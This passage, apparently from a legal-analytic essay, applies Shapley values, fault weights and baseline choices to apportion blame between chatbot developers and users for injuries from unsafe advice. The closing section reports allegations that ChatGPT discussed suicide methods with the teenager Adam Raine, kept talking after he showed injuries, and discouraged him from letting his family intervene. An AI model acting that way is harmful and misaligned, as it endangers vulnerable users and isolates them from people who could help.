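The averages add up to 0.58, so the user's share of the excess risk is 41 percent and the model's is 59 percent. Each party bears the risk its failure creates on its own, plus half of the 0.32 that arises only when both fail.

If a court applied these percentages to the $1,000,000 loss, the developer would pay about $586,000. But the percentages attribute the whole loss to the two failures, including the part due to background risk. Dividing by the full risk of 0.60 instead attributes $567,000 to the developer and $400,000 to the user's carelessness. The user would also have to bear the remaining $33,000, which is due to the background risk.

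The Shapley values are the same whether 320 or 400 of the 1,000 careless users needed both failures to be hurt, so that uncertainty doesn't affect the shares. If the number is 320, the user's share is 80 + 160 = 240 injuries and the model's is 180 + 160 = 340. If it is 400, each side gets 200 of those, the model also gets the 100 that the reply alone would have caused, and the two split the 80 that either failure alone would have caused, so the totals are again 240 and 340. To calculate these shares, an expert witness would need only the four risks in the running example's table, but nobody has such numbers for a real chatbot without simulating many conversations.

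### Are the axioms fair rules for blame?

Shapley proved that only this formula has four particular properties, called axioms, so anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept the shares. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) considers what each axiom would mean in a courtroom.

**Efficiency** means that the shares add up to the total. This rule is easier to defend for dividing money than for dividing moral blame. A court needs it because the victim should recover the whole loss and no more. But if two people plan a murder together, each seems fully to blame, and a third accomplice wouldn't make either of them less so. The philosopher David Cooper compared some collective wrongs to a stew, in which no single ingredient accounts for a definite amount of the flavour.

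The **null player** axiom gives a share of zero to anyone whose conduct adds nothing to the harm any group causes. It matches the legal requirement that a breach caused the harm. As a moral rule it is too lenient. Someone who stirs sugar into a cup, believing it to be poison, causes no harm but still deserves blame.

**Symmetry** requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every group that either could join. This is why the joint 0.32 is split equally. Symmetry is the hardest axiom to defend when dividing blame, because a company that skipped its safety tests and a user who forgot to ring her doctor would each get half of the joint harm. The economist H. Peyton Young accepted symmetry only where the parties don't differ in some other way relevant to the division, as Ferey and Dehez note in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016). That condition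 isn't met when one party is more at fault than the other.

**Additivity** applies when there are several losses to divide. Suppose three polluters, A, B and C, damage two fish farms. Waste from either A or B alone would have ruined the first farm, and waste from either B or C alone would have ruined the second. A judge can hold two trials, in which A and B split the first loss and B and C split the second, or a single trial over the combined loss. Under an additive rule, each polluter pays the same total either way. That seems right for a user's hospital bills and lost wages, where the number of hearings shouldn't affect what anyone owes.

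Young later showed that one requirement can replace both additivity and the null player axiom. A player's share must depend only on that player's own marginal contributions, and it must not fall when those contributions rise. A fact about the user would then change the developer's share only if it changed the effect of the reply.

### From a group's blame to each member's

In the fishermen example, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gave each person almost no blame for a collapse that the group plainly caused. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) address this problem by assessing groups first. For each course of action a group could feasibly have coordinated on, they estimate how much it would have lowered the probability of harm, then discount that figure for how burdensome it would have been. The group's blameworthiness is the highest resulting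 figure. They calculate this for every possible group, take the results as the function v, and use Shapley values to divide the whole group's blameworthiness among its members.

In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if 10 or more of them overfish. If all 100 could easily have agreed on limits, the group's blameworthiness is close to 1 and, by symmetry, each fisherman's is about 1/100. If no two of them share a language, agreement would be so hard to reach that the group has hardly any blame to divide.

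A second example shows how beliefs and costs affect the result. A committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass, but five members vote no. One of the five believed that each of the others had a 60 percent chance of voting yes and that joint social pressure would raise it. Changing her own vote would have cost her 2,000 units. Given her beliefs, the committee's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. A colleague with the same beliefs, for whom switching would have cost 500 units, has a blameworthiness of 0.120. A member who voted yes still has 0.022, because she could have pressured the others. By the same reasoning, an app operator that wrote careful instructions for its chatbot might bear a little blame for not pressing the developer to fix the model.

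In the running example, the user could have lowered the risk by 0.40, the developer by 0.50 and the two together by 0.58. The Shapley values of these reductions are again 0.24 for the user and 0.34 for the developer, so the shares are the same whether we start from good conduct and add failures or start from the accident and remove them.

The cost discount changes the shares. With a $200 doctor's visit and N at $1,000, as before, the user's figure is 0.32. The figure for the pair becomes 0.50, because changing only the reply (0.50 at no cost) now scores higher than changing both (0.58 × 0.8 = 0.46). The user's Shapley value falls to 0.16 and the developer's stays at 0.34, so the user's share is 32 percent and the developer's is 68 percent.

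Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that their measure does not account for how far each party departed from legal norms. Choosing whose beliefs to use is also harder for a group than for one person, because a group has no single set of beliefs. They suggest using either one member's beliefs or the beliefs society thinks a reasonable person should have.

### What the other methods give up

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares the Shapley value with four other ways of assigning blame to agents who act together over many steps. The loss to be divided is the gap between the agents' actual performance and the best they could have achieved.

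| Method | An agent's blame | Total blame | Can better conduct raise an agent's blame? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal contribution | What the agent could have gained by changing alone | Can exceed the loss | No |
| Max-efficient rationality | Set to make the total as large as possible, without charging any group more than it could have gained by itself | Never exceeds the loss | Yes |
| Shapley value | Average contribution over all orders | Equals the loss | Yes |
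| Banzhaf index | Average contribution over all groups, each counted equally | Can exceed the loss | Yes |
| Average participation | An equal split of each group's possible gain among the members who matter, averaged over groups | Never exceeds the loss | Only if it changes which agents matter |

They propose average participation as a compromise, because they prove that no method can have all the properties they want. Any method whose shares add up to the loss, and which gives equal contributors equal blame and non-contributors none, will sometimes raise an agent's blame even though its conduct got no worse.

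A small game from their proof shows why. Two agents, Ann and Ben, each choose 0, 1 or 2. They earn nothing if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 2 or if one chooses 0 and the other 2, and 0.9 points otherwise. If Ben chooses 1, they earn 0.9 whatever Ann does, which is 1.1 below the best result. If Ann chose 0, Ben could have gained the missing 1.1 by switching to 2, while Ann could have gained nothing by switching alone, so Ben gets all the blame. If Ann chose 1, neither could have improved the result alone, and they get 0.55 each. Ann's blame therefore rises from 0 to 0.55 even though her choice doesn't affect the result.

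This happens because Ann's blame depends on whether her conduct left Ben a way to prevent the harm. That can be reasonable. A user who tells her doctor about a chatbot's schedule gives the doctor a chance to stop it, and we might blame her less for that even if the doctor does nothing. But this dependence makes Shapley shares unreliable for rewarding improvement.

The experiments confirmed this in simple simulated worlds. In one, an agent steered a figure across a grid where some squares carried penalties, and a second agent could override it for a small penalty. The second agent planned its moves using a prediction of the first agent's behaviour. It should have received the least blame when that prediction was accurate. It did under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

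In another experiment, four agents earned a reward only if enough of them moved to the lower level of a graph, and none ever did. When one agent would have been enough, the blame assigned by marginal contribution added up to more than the loss. When two were needed, marginal contribution assigned no blame, since no agent could have earned the reward by moving alone. Shapley values always added up to the full loss. This matters for bad-advice cases, where the harm often depends on a combination of failures.

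Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested what happens when the agents' behaviour has to be estimated. Applying the Shapley formula to a best guess typically assigned too much blame to some agent. They therefore tried a cautious version, which gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. It never assigned anyone too much blame, but it left more of the loss unassigned as the uncertainty grew. In a lawsuit, the injured person would have to bear that unassigned part.

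### Causation first, fault second

The Restatement's apportionment volume recommends two steps for harm with several causes. The jury first divides the damages by causation as far as it can, so that nobody pays for a part they didn't cause. It then divides each remaining part by percentages of responsibility. Ferey and Dehez show that this procedure produces a weighted Shapley value, which splits jointly caused harm by assigned weights instead of equally.

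They concentrate on sequential liability games, where one wrongdoer causes some damage and later ones make it worse. Suppose that three wrongdoers act in turn and add damage of d₁, d₂ and d₃. Without the first, nothing would have happened, and without the second, the third would have had nothing to aggravate. The Shapley values are:

- First wrongdoer: d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3
- Second wrongdoer: d₂/2 + d₃/3
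- Third wrongdoer: d₃/3

Nobody pays for damage that occurred before they acted. The injured person can also be a player, and her compensation then falls by her own share.

The English case *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001) closely follows the weighted version. Mrs Webb, whose leg had been vulnerable since childhood polio, tripped on the badly maintained forecourt of the bank, her employer. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The Court of Appeal valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank had to pay all of the first sum and 25 percent of the second. The hospital trust had to pay the other 75 percent because the judges thought it much more to blame for the amputation. The bank's total was therefore £81,947 and the trust's £84,006. A weighted Shapley value gives the same division with a weight of 1 for the bank and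 3 for the trust, although the judges never mentioned game theory.

The same weights can be applied to the running example. Suppose a jury thinks the developer was three times as much at fault as the user. The joint part of 0.32 then splits into 0.08 for the user and 0.24 for the model:

| | Alone | Joint part | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 28 percent |
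| Model | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 72 percent |

The developer would pay about $724,000, compared with $586,000 under equal weights.

The weights can change the result only within limits. Ferey and Dehez call a division unobjectionable if no group of wrongdoers pays less than the harm it would have caused by itself, or more than the harm it added. By that test, the user's share must be between 0.08 and 0.40, or 14 to 69 percent of the total. A jury that assigned her only 10 percent would be charging the developer for injuries that her carelessness would have caused even after a safe reply.

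In these games, every unobjectionable division corresponds to some set of weights, so we can work backwards from a verdict to the weights it implies. If a jury put 30 percent on the user, it implicitly gave her 29 percent of the fault for the joint part. Under Florida's 50 percent threshold, she would lose her claim only if her weight were above 66 percent. The threshold looks less arbitrary this way, though a small error in the risk figures could still decide the case.

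The running example, however, fits the Restatement less closely than *Webb* does. The judges in *Webb* could value the fall and the amputation separately. The user in the running example has one injury, and the 0.08, 0.18 and 0.32 are probabilities, not parts of that injury or of her hospital bill. A court might well treat the whole $1,000,000 as a single indivisible harm and apply the 1 to 3 ratio directly, which would make her share 25 percent instead of 28. Ferey and Dehez face the same difficulty with asbestos, where several companies each raised a worker's risk of disease. They suggest using the expected damage from each group of companies, and the running example takes the same approach.

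A court should use weights that reflect fault alone, as percentages do in Canada. An American jury's usual percentages already reflect causal strength, so using them would count causation twice, once in the separate parts and again in the division of the joint part.

### When there are more causes than necessary

The equal-weights formula assigns half the harm to each of the two poisoners, though neither is responsible under the but-for test. Whichever poisoner we imagine arriving first adds the whole harm and the other adds nothing, and each comes first in one of the two possible orders. Ferey and Dehez explain that the but-for test fails because it measures only what a person adds when everyone else has already acted, not what the same person adds to smaller groups.

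In their pollution example, three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a salmon pond, and the fish die if the total goes above 75. The largest firm tips the pond over the limit in four of the six possible orders in which the firms could pollute, and each of the others does so in one, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Under the but-for test, the largest firm would pay for everything, because removing either of the other two alone would not have saved the fish.

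Suppose a bridge collapses under 16 units of weight. A train weighing 10 is crossing it, and three people have left loads of 6, 3 and 3 on it. With the train there, either the heavy load or the two light ones together would cause the collapse. The Shapley values are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Yet the large polluter was necessary but could not have killed the fish alone, while the heavy load was unnecessary but would have brought down the bridge without the other two loads. Someone who thinks being necessary is worse than being sufficient, or the reverse, will object that the formula gives the large polluter and the person who left the heavy load the same share.

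Preemption is a more serious difficulty. If v records only who threw a rock and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy each get half the blame, although only Suzy's rock hit it. Likewise, the website with the same bad schedule, open in a browser tab the user never read, would get as much blame as the chatbot whose schedule the user followed. Before averaging, a court would need to exclude parties like Billy and the website with a test of actual causation, such as Halpern and Pearl's.

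Fault weights can also give the guiltier party the smaller share when either act alone was enough to cause the harm. If one poisoner has a weight of 1 and a guiltier one has a weight of 3, the weighted formula first assigns each of them the whole death, then deducts the overlap in proportion to the weights. The guiltier poisoner gets the larger deduction and bears only a quarter of the responsibility. Ferey and Dehez's match between weights and unobjectionable divisions doesn't extend to this case, because no division is unobjectionable when each party alone would have caused the full harm. The sensible course is to divide the overlap directly by fault, so that the guiltier poisoner bears three quarters.

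That repair brings back the problem of counting injuries. If either failure alone would have hurt 80 of the 1,000 careless users, dividing those 80 injuries by fault gives the user 21 percent of the excess and the model 79, instead of 28 and 72. With unequal weights, the expert needs to know how many such injuries there were, which can't be worked out from the risk figures.

### Blameless, remote and extra contributors

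A method based only on contributions can blame someone who did nothing wrong. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, two cars collide at a junction. One driver ignored a stop sign but could have done nothing else to prevent the crash. The other obeyed every rule, but would probably have avoided the crash by breaking the speed limit. A method that considers only outcomes would assign more of the blame to the law-abiding driver.

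*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) avoids this by measuring every contribution relative to due care, the level of precaution the law requires. Someone who took due care adds nothing to any group and so pays nothing. The law-abiding driver would therefore pay nothing, and neither would a developer whose model gave a reasonable warning. This answers the objection as long as a court can determine what due care was, which is harder for a chatbot user than for a driver.

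The formula also has trouble with remote causes, because it has no rule like proximate cause to exclude them. In the earlier example, Dante backed into the surgeon's Porsche, which left the surgeon's patient with a less experienced doctor. If the patient's death required both Dante's mistake and a mistake by that doctor, the formula would assign Dante half the responsibility.

A court can deal with this as the judges in *Webb* did. Before setting any percentages, they decided that the hospital's negligence had not broken the chain of causation from the fall. Courts can similarly use proximate cause to determine who counts as a player for which harm, then use the formula to divide the harm among those who remain. This excludes Dante, but the formula can't answer the hardest question in many chatbot cases, which is whether the user's own act ended the developer's liability.

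The number of players also affects the shares. Suppose the unsafe reply in the running example required failures by both the developer and a separate app operator. With three players and equal weights, the user bears a third of the joint 0.32 instead of half. Her share falls from 41 to 32 percent, although the four risks are the same. A defendant could exploit this by bringing in every other party whose care would have prevented the injury, since each added party would reduce the defendant's share.

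Weights can correct for that. If the two companies together get the same weight as the user, her share returns to 41 percent. But somebody has to decide that this is the right correction, because the formula gives no reason to prefer it. Somebody also has to decide whether the developer was three times as blameworthy as the user. Critics can fairly reply that the moral judgment is made in choosing the weights, and that the formula only makes the result look precise.

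The reply only partly succeeds. In the running example, the weights apply to 0.32 of the 0.58, so the other 45 percent of the excess risk is divided without any judgment about fault. The method also separates two disagreements that a single jury percentage hides. More evidence might settle whether an unsafe reply doubles or triples the risk, but it probably won't settle whether the company's haste was worse than the user's carelessness.

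### Incentives for developers and users

Most of these arguments concern fairness after an injury. Economists also care whether a rule leads people to take precautions beforehand, and the but-for test can fail to do so.

Lando and Schweizer imagine two firms that can each prevent their pollution at a cost of 49. If one firm pollutes, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Each fish is worth 1. It would be best for both to prevent their pollution, since that costs 98 in total and saves fish worth 100. But if each expects the other to pollute, the but-for test makes it liable for only the 30 extra fish its own pollution kills. Paying 30 is cheaper than preventing the pollution for 49, so both pollute. Under the Shapley value, each firm pays (70 + 30)/2 = 50, which is just enough to make prevention worthwhile.

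The general result requires that anyone who takes due care owe nothing and that the careless parties together cover the full loss their carelessness caused. When both conditions hold and the parties act at the same time, there is no stable outcome in which people take too little care. Lando and Schweizer extend the result to victims who could have protected themselves, as long as the victim counts as a player.

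With two injurers, the but-for test fails in this way when the joint harm is smaller than the sum of the separate harms. In the running example, the joint harm is 0.58, far more than the sum of 0.26. The but-for amounts are 0.40 and 0.50, which together more than cover the loss, so the Shapley value isn't needed to make either party careful. It would matter more if two chatbots gave a user the same dangerous schedule and each developer blamed the other.

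An unsafe reply to a careless user would cost the developer an expected $340,000, while a safe one costs almost nothing. After an unsafe reply, carelessness costs the user an expected $240,000 in uncompensated loss, while seeing the doctor costs $200. She already has a much stronger reason than compensation rules to avoid an injury, so the incentive argument is mainly about companies.

This is compatible with Triantafyllou and colleagues' finding that the Shapley value can fail to reward better conduct. They compare each agent with the best it could have done given what the others did, so the standard changes with the others' behaviour. Lando and Schweizer set the standard in advance, and anyone who meets it avoids liability.

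Timing may complicate the result, because a chatbot replies before the user acts. Ferey and Dehez note that when one wrongdoer acts after another, the best incentives may require the first to pay for all the damage and the second to pay again for the part it added. The payments would then exceed the loss, which breaks the efficiency axiom and overcompensates the victim unless the surplus goes to someone else. Lando and Schweizer think their result still holds if the second party's standard of care doesn't depend on what the first party did. That is plausible for a user who can't tell a safe schedule from a dangerous one and should see her doctor in either case. It is less plausible if the reply was so strange that a reasonable person would have been suspicious, because the developer's failure would then have raised the user's standard of care.

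## Compared with what? How the baseline changes the shares

Every share calculated so far compares the unsafe reply with a safe one and the careless user with a careful one. The alternative conduct in such a comparison is the baseline, and all the numerical methods depend on it. Suppose the developer argues that a user without its chatbot would have searched the web instead. The results would have mixed medical pages with forum posts, so let a search be riskier than a safe reply but less risky than the unsafe one:

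| | Web search | Unsafe reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful user | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Careless user | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The unsafe reply now adds 0.15 to a careful user's risk and 0.20 to a careless user's, an average of 0.175. Carelessness adds 0.35 after a search and 0.40 after the unsafe reply, an average of 0.375. These averages are the Shapley values, and by this measure the user bears most of the responsibility, although the conversation and the injury are the same as before.

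| | Compared with a safe reply | Compared with a web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley share, user | 41% | 68% |
| Shapley share, model | 59% | 32% |
| Probability of necessity, carelessness | 67% | 67% |
| Probability of necessity, unsafe reply | 83% | 33% |
| Degree of responsibility, user | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Degree of responsibility, model | 0.90 | 0.46 |

(The last two rows again assume that each user has one fixed threshold of vulnerability.)

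On a loss of $1,000,000, the developer's Shapley share falls from $586,000 to $318,000. In court, the change could defeat the user's whole claim before a jury assigns percentages of responsibility, because a 33 percent probability of necessity is below the civil standard of "more likely than not".

The probability of necessity is 33 percent if each user's vulnerability is fixed. If pure chance decides who gets hurt, it is the chance of escaping injury after a search, which is 60 percent, and the reply passes the civil test. If hidden differences between users and chance both play a part, it could be anywhere from 33 to 67 percent. The role of chance could therefore decide the case when the baseline is a search, though it made no difference to who passed the test when the baseline was a safe reply.

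The user's conduct also has to be compared with a baseline. If a court thought that a reasonable person who had received no warning would not have called a doctor either, the user's actual conduct would be the baseline and her contribution would be zero. The developer would then be responsible for the whole excess risk of 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

### Refusal, search engines and rival models

If the complaint is that the chatbot did its job badly, the natural baseline is a safe reply, because this comparison keeps the chatbot and changes only the faulty reply. However, anyone can write a perfect answer once they know how the user was hurt. A fairer baseline is the reply that a reasonably designed model would have given.

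Families often ask for refusal. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raine family says in its lawsuit that ChatGPT should automatically end conversations when users discuss methods of self-harm. But a refusal doesn't determine what the user does next. In the running example, suppose some careless users would respond to a bare refusal by searching the web, and the rest would do as well as after a safe reply. If vulnerability is fixed, the unsafe reply passes the civil test only if fewer than two thirds of the careless users would have searched. Refusal may also cause harm. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that OpenAI had deliberately trained ChatGPT not to cut off such conversations, and a developer could argue that a user in distress is worse off if the chatbot stops replying.

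Comparing the harm with what would have happened without the chatbot measures what the chatbot added. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin use a similar baseline when they compare a human-AI system with a person deciding alone. This baseline also takes into account problems the user already had. Miers (2026), in *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, points out that users in the current lawsuits had shown warning signs before they used a chatbot. Those signs are a good reason not to assume that the baseline risk was zero, but they don't show how much the conversations added to it.

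A developer might also argue that its chatbot prevents as many injuries as it causes. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show that two treatments can have the same survival rate even though only one of them harms patients. In their example, half the patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both have a survival rate of 80 percent, but only the second kills patients who would have lived without treatment, and they make up a tenth of all patients. A chatbot could likewise have the same injury rate as a search engine while injuring people who would have been unharmed if they had used the search engine.

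The search engine is a more specific version of the no-chatbot baseline, and the user's browsing history may show that it is realistic. But it resembles the excuse Alice could give in another of Richens and colleagues' examples, where she steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, but Alice still harmed him. Richens and colleagues get that result by imagining that Alice doesn't steal the clubs and that Eve, as actually happened, doesn't steal them either. A developer whose only defence is that a reckless website would have supplied the same schedule is in Alice's position. The defence is stronger if the search would have led to ordinary medical pages that the user might have misread, because no second wrongdoer is involved.

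A rival model is useful evidence of what was feasible. If another company's chatbot reliably gave a warning, the developer can hardly claim that warnings were impossible. A rival's failure to warn is much weaker evidence that they were. If two chatbots both gave the unsafe schedule and each developer could use the other's reply as the baseline, neither reply would count as adding risk, and developers who were all equally careless would owe their users nothing.

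### The baseline in a design-defect claim

American product law considerably narrows the choice of baseline. Under a rule in the 1998 Restatement on products liability, the injured person must show that the manufacturer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design, that the alternative would have prevented or reduced the injury, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Twerski and Henderson, who helped draft the rule, review it in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009). They list 25 states whose decisions fairly clearly support it, and argue that courts elsewhere nearly always require the same proof in practice. They were defending their own work, and some courts reject their wording. Illinois's supreme court declined to adopt the rule in 2008, though it borrowed the Restatement's list of factors for weighing a design's risks against its benefits.

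The alternative must be a safer version of the same kind of product. Twerski and Henderson contrast this with "category liability", under which a court would decide that a whole type of product does more harm than good, and they wrote that American courts had never imposed it. For example, removing the alcohol from a drink would make it safer but would also destroy its appeal to the majority of drinkers, who don't abuse alcohol. A New York court dismissed a claim that a tobacco company should have sold light cigarettes instead of regular ones, reasoning that one is not a substitute for the other.

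A design-defect claim therefore can't normally use "no chatbot" as its baseline, or a search engine, which is a different product. The baseline is the same chatbot with a better safeguard. In the running example, that is the safe reply, which gives the model a 59 percent share. A developer might borrow the cigarette argument and say that a chatbot that refuses every medical question is a different product. That may defeat a demand for blanket refusal, but a chatbot that adds a warning to a dosing schedule is still the same product.

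The lawsuits follow this pattern. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads design defect as both strict liability and negligence. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs in a case over Zane Shamblin's death named genuine refusal or termination of self-harm conversations as a feasible safer alternative. Another firm, Tyson & Mendes, describes the Raine family's argument that OpenAI had already programmed ChatGPT to refuse some requests automatically, such as those that would violate copyright. This is good evidence that refusal was technically possible, but weaker evidence that it would have prevented the death, since a person in crisis may react to a refusal differently from someone asking for copyrighted material.

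Web searches can still matter as evidence of causation. If the user in the running example would have ignored a safe reply and found a schedule elsewhere, the safer design would not have protected her. The 0.10 risk for careless users after a safe reply has to include users who would do this, and the developer will argue that the true figure is higher.

California also allows a comparison with what consumers expect. In 1970, falling lumber hurt Ray Barker while he was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground. His expert said the loader should have had outriggers, stabilising arms that rest on the ground. The defence replied that no competing loader with a similar lifting height had them, and that an experienced operator would know a loader was no substitute for a crane. The jury found for the defendants, but the state's supreme court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had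 told jurors to ask whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous" for its intended use. Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, wrote that a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or if its benefits don't outweigh its risks. He was partly concerned that a manufacturer might otherwise escape liability because consumers already knew its products were dangerous.

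California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), covers foreseeable misuse as well as use. Defence lawyers almost always prefer the risk-benefit test, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions*, because it lets them present evidence about a product's benefits and the cost of a safer design. The expectation test can establish that a chatbot was defective, but it doesn't provide a number for the alternative risk, so an expert who wants to calculate the probability of necessity still has to choose a specific reply or design for comparison.

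### Norms and default outcomes

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) try to explain why some comparisons seem right and others far-fetched by ranking possible situations from more to less normal. They discuss a homeowner whose flowers die in hot, dry weather while she is on holiday. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been different or if her neighbour had watered them. Some philosophers count the neighbour's inaction as a cause and others don't, although they agree about what would have saved the flowers. On Halpern and Hitchcock's account, people who think neighbours ought to water flowers find the inaction abnormal, and so are more willing to call it a cause.

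Halpern lists several sources of normality, including how often something happens, moral rules and accepted conventions. Legal standards are another. When a seat belt breaks in a crash, we may blame the manufacturer if the belt was weaker than the law required, and the force of the crash if the belt met the standard. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a standard for medical replies. Without one, each side can choose the definition of normal that suits it.

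The choice of baseline matters most when bad conduct is common. Suppose most users never check a chatbot's medical advice with a doctor. Carelessness is then statistically normal, which would reduce the user's share to zero. But it may still be morally or legally abnormal, which would leave her share at 41 percent. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) criticises Halpern and Hitchcock for using a single ranking for both kinds of normality, and proposes probabilities for what is usual and a separate set of norms for what is right. That separation would help a court, because evidence about what most users do is relevant to what the developer should have foreseen but doesn't settle how careful users ought to be.

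The baseline can also determine whether an outcome counts as harm at all. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm relative to a default level of well-being. Roughly, an act harms someone if it leaves them below the default and causes a worse outcome than some alternative act would have. For example, a customer who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the United States, where the waiter can expect one, but not in a European country where tips are unusual.

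Beckers and colleagues give an example close to the chatbot cases. A hospital uses an AI system that is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family says a human would probably have caught the tumour. The hospital answers that using the system was the best available policy, so the death should be compared only with outcomes possible under that policy. They treat this as a dispute about the default, which their definition can express but not resolve.

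Richens and colleagues compare an action with a default action instead of a default outcome. They measure harm by how much better off the person would have been, on average, if the default action had been taken. If all that matters is whether the user gets hurt, the harm of the unsafe reply to an injured user is its probability of necessity, which is 0.83 if the default is a safe reply and 0.33 if it is a search. They offer no general rule for choosing the default. For a doctor who fails to give the treatment that clinical guidelines require, the default is to treat. For a bystander with no duty of care, the default is to do nothing, so a bystander who does nothing has failed to help the patient but has not harmed them.

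Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is the recommended treatment, a doctor who gives it causes no harm even when the patient has a fatal allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues answer that the default need not be the recommended treatment, and that to find out whether the drug itself harmed the patient, we should compare it with no treatment. They also offer a counterexample to Beckers and colleagues' definition, in which an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. A second sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried. The definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, because it allows a comparison with a rescue attempt in which the second sniper doesn't shoot.

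The two accounts correspond roughly to the two legal tests. A consumer's expectation of safety is a default outcome, and a reasonable alternative design is a default action. The alternative-design test is more useful for dividing damages because it specifies what the developer should have done, so an expert can try to estimate the injuries that would have occurred under that design.

### How many parties are there?

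If responsibility is divided equally, counting a model maker and an app operator separately cuts the user's share of a joint harm from one half to one third, even though the facts are the same. The Carrier complaint names three OpenAI entities and Sam Altman. If we treated each defendant as a separate necessary party, a user who was also at fault would bear only one fifth. Such a count can be arbitrary because it makes the user's share depend on the company's legal structure. Giving the companies a single combined weight avoids this problem, and works well if they jointly controlled the reply. It is harder to justify if the app operator independently removed a warning that the model maker had supplied.

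Dividing responsibility also requires deciding whom to leave out. Halpern imagines a hospital with 100 doctors, none of whom treats a patient called Billy. Any of them could have treated him, but only one was assigned to him. If the causal model has a variable for every doctor, the basic definition makes all 100 omissions causes of Billy's continued illness. Adding normality to the definition leaves only the assigned doctor's omission as a cause, because doctors don't usually treat other doctors' patients. By the same reasoning, a pharmacist who never saw the chatbot's schedule should not reduce the developer's share, even though she could have prevented the injury if someone had asked her.

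### When the reply makes the user careless

The running example has treated the user's care and the model's reply as independent. Now suppose that 30 percent of users are careless after a safe reply and 70 percent after an unsafe one, perhaps because a confident schedule makes a doctor seem unnecessary. The average risk of injury is then:

- Safe reply: 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.044
- Unsafe reply: 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.480

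The model's total effect is 0.480 − 0.044 = 0.436. If we keep the reply unsafe but return the chance of carelessness to 0.3, the risk falls from 0.480 to 0.320, so 0.16 of the effect depends on the change in users' behaviour.

Even that 0.16 depends on the baseline. If the reply were safe, the same rise in carelessness would add only 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032. The other 0.128 requires both the extra carelessness and the bad schedule, so it is another joint harm.

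Richens and colleagues distinguish an action's direct harm from the indirect harm it does through something else, such as another person's conduct. Which one matters depends on the question. They compare a thief who takes $1 from Bob, and so prevents a worse thief from taking $2, with someone who kills Bob painlessly to spare him from being tortured to death. The causal models are identical, but people tend to say the thief harmed Bob and the killer did not. We can therefore use the mathematics to isolate the 0.16, but not to decide whom to assign it to.

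The developer has the weaker case for excluding it because, as with proximate cause, the user's carelessness is one of the risks that made the reply unsafe. The developer can answer that influence isn't control, and that an adult with access to a doctor could still have asked one.

One compromise is to hold the user responsible only for carelessness she would have shown anyway. Of 70 users who were careless after the unsafe reply, 30 would also have been careless after a safe one, assuming that the unsafe reply made nobody more careful. The chance that the reply caused an injured user's carelessness is therefore 40 in 70, or 57 percent. If users who would have been careless anyway bear the usual 41 percent and the others bear nothing, the average share is 18 percent, and the deduction from $1,000,000 falls from about $414,000 to $177,000.

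A court would struggle to tell which group a user belonged to, because her transcript shows how she behaved after only one of the two replies. Her earlier habits might help. If she had always called her doctor before changing a dose, and stopped only after months of chatbot advice, her family could plausibly argue that little of the carelessness was her own.

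## Suicide after long conversations with a chatbot

If a chatbot can make its user more careless, it might also influence a decision to die. Families suing over suicides claim that chatbots had this influence. In the best-known case, OpenAI responds that the user was already at risk and misused the product, and that the product did not cause the death.

### Two accounts of Adam Raine's death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in California, died on April 11, 2025. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which gives his parents' account, alleges that he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and by late autumn was asking it whether he had a mental illness. When he wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him, ChatGPT allegedly replied that many anxious people find solace in such thoughts. It allegedly discussed methods with him from January 2025. The complaint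 also alleges that when he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts, the system identified a medical emergency but continued the conversation.

The allegations about Adam's family matter a great deal for causation. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to, and offered their conversation as the place where someone would really see him. When he mentioned feeling close to his brother, it allegedly answered that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see.

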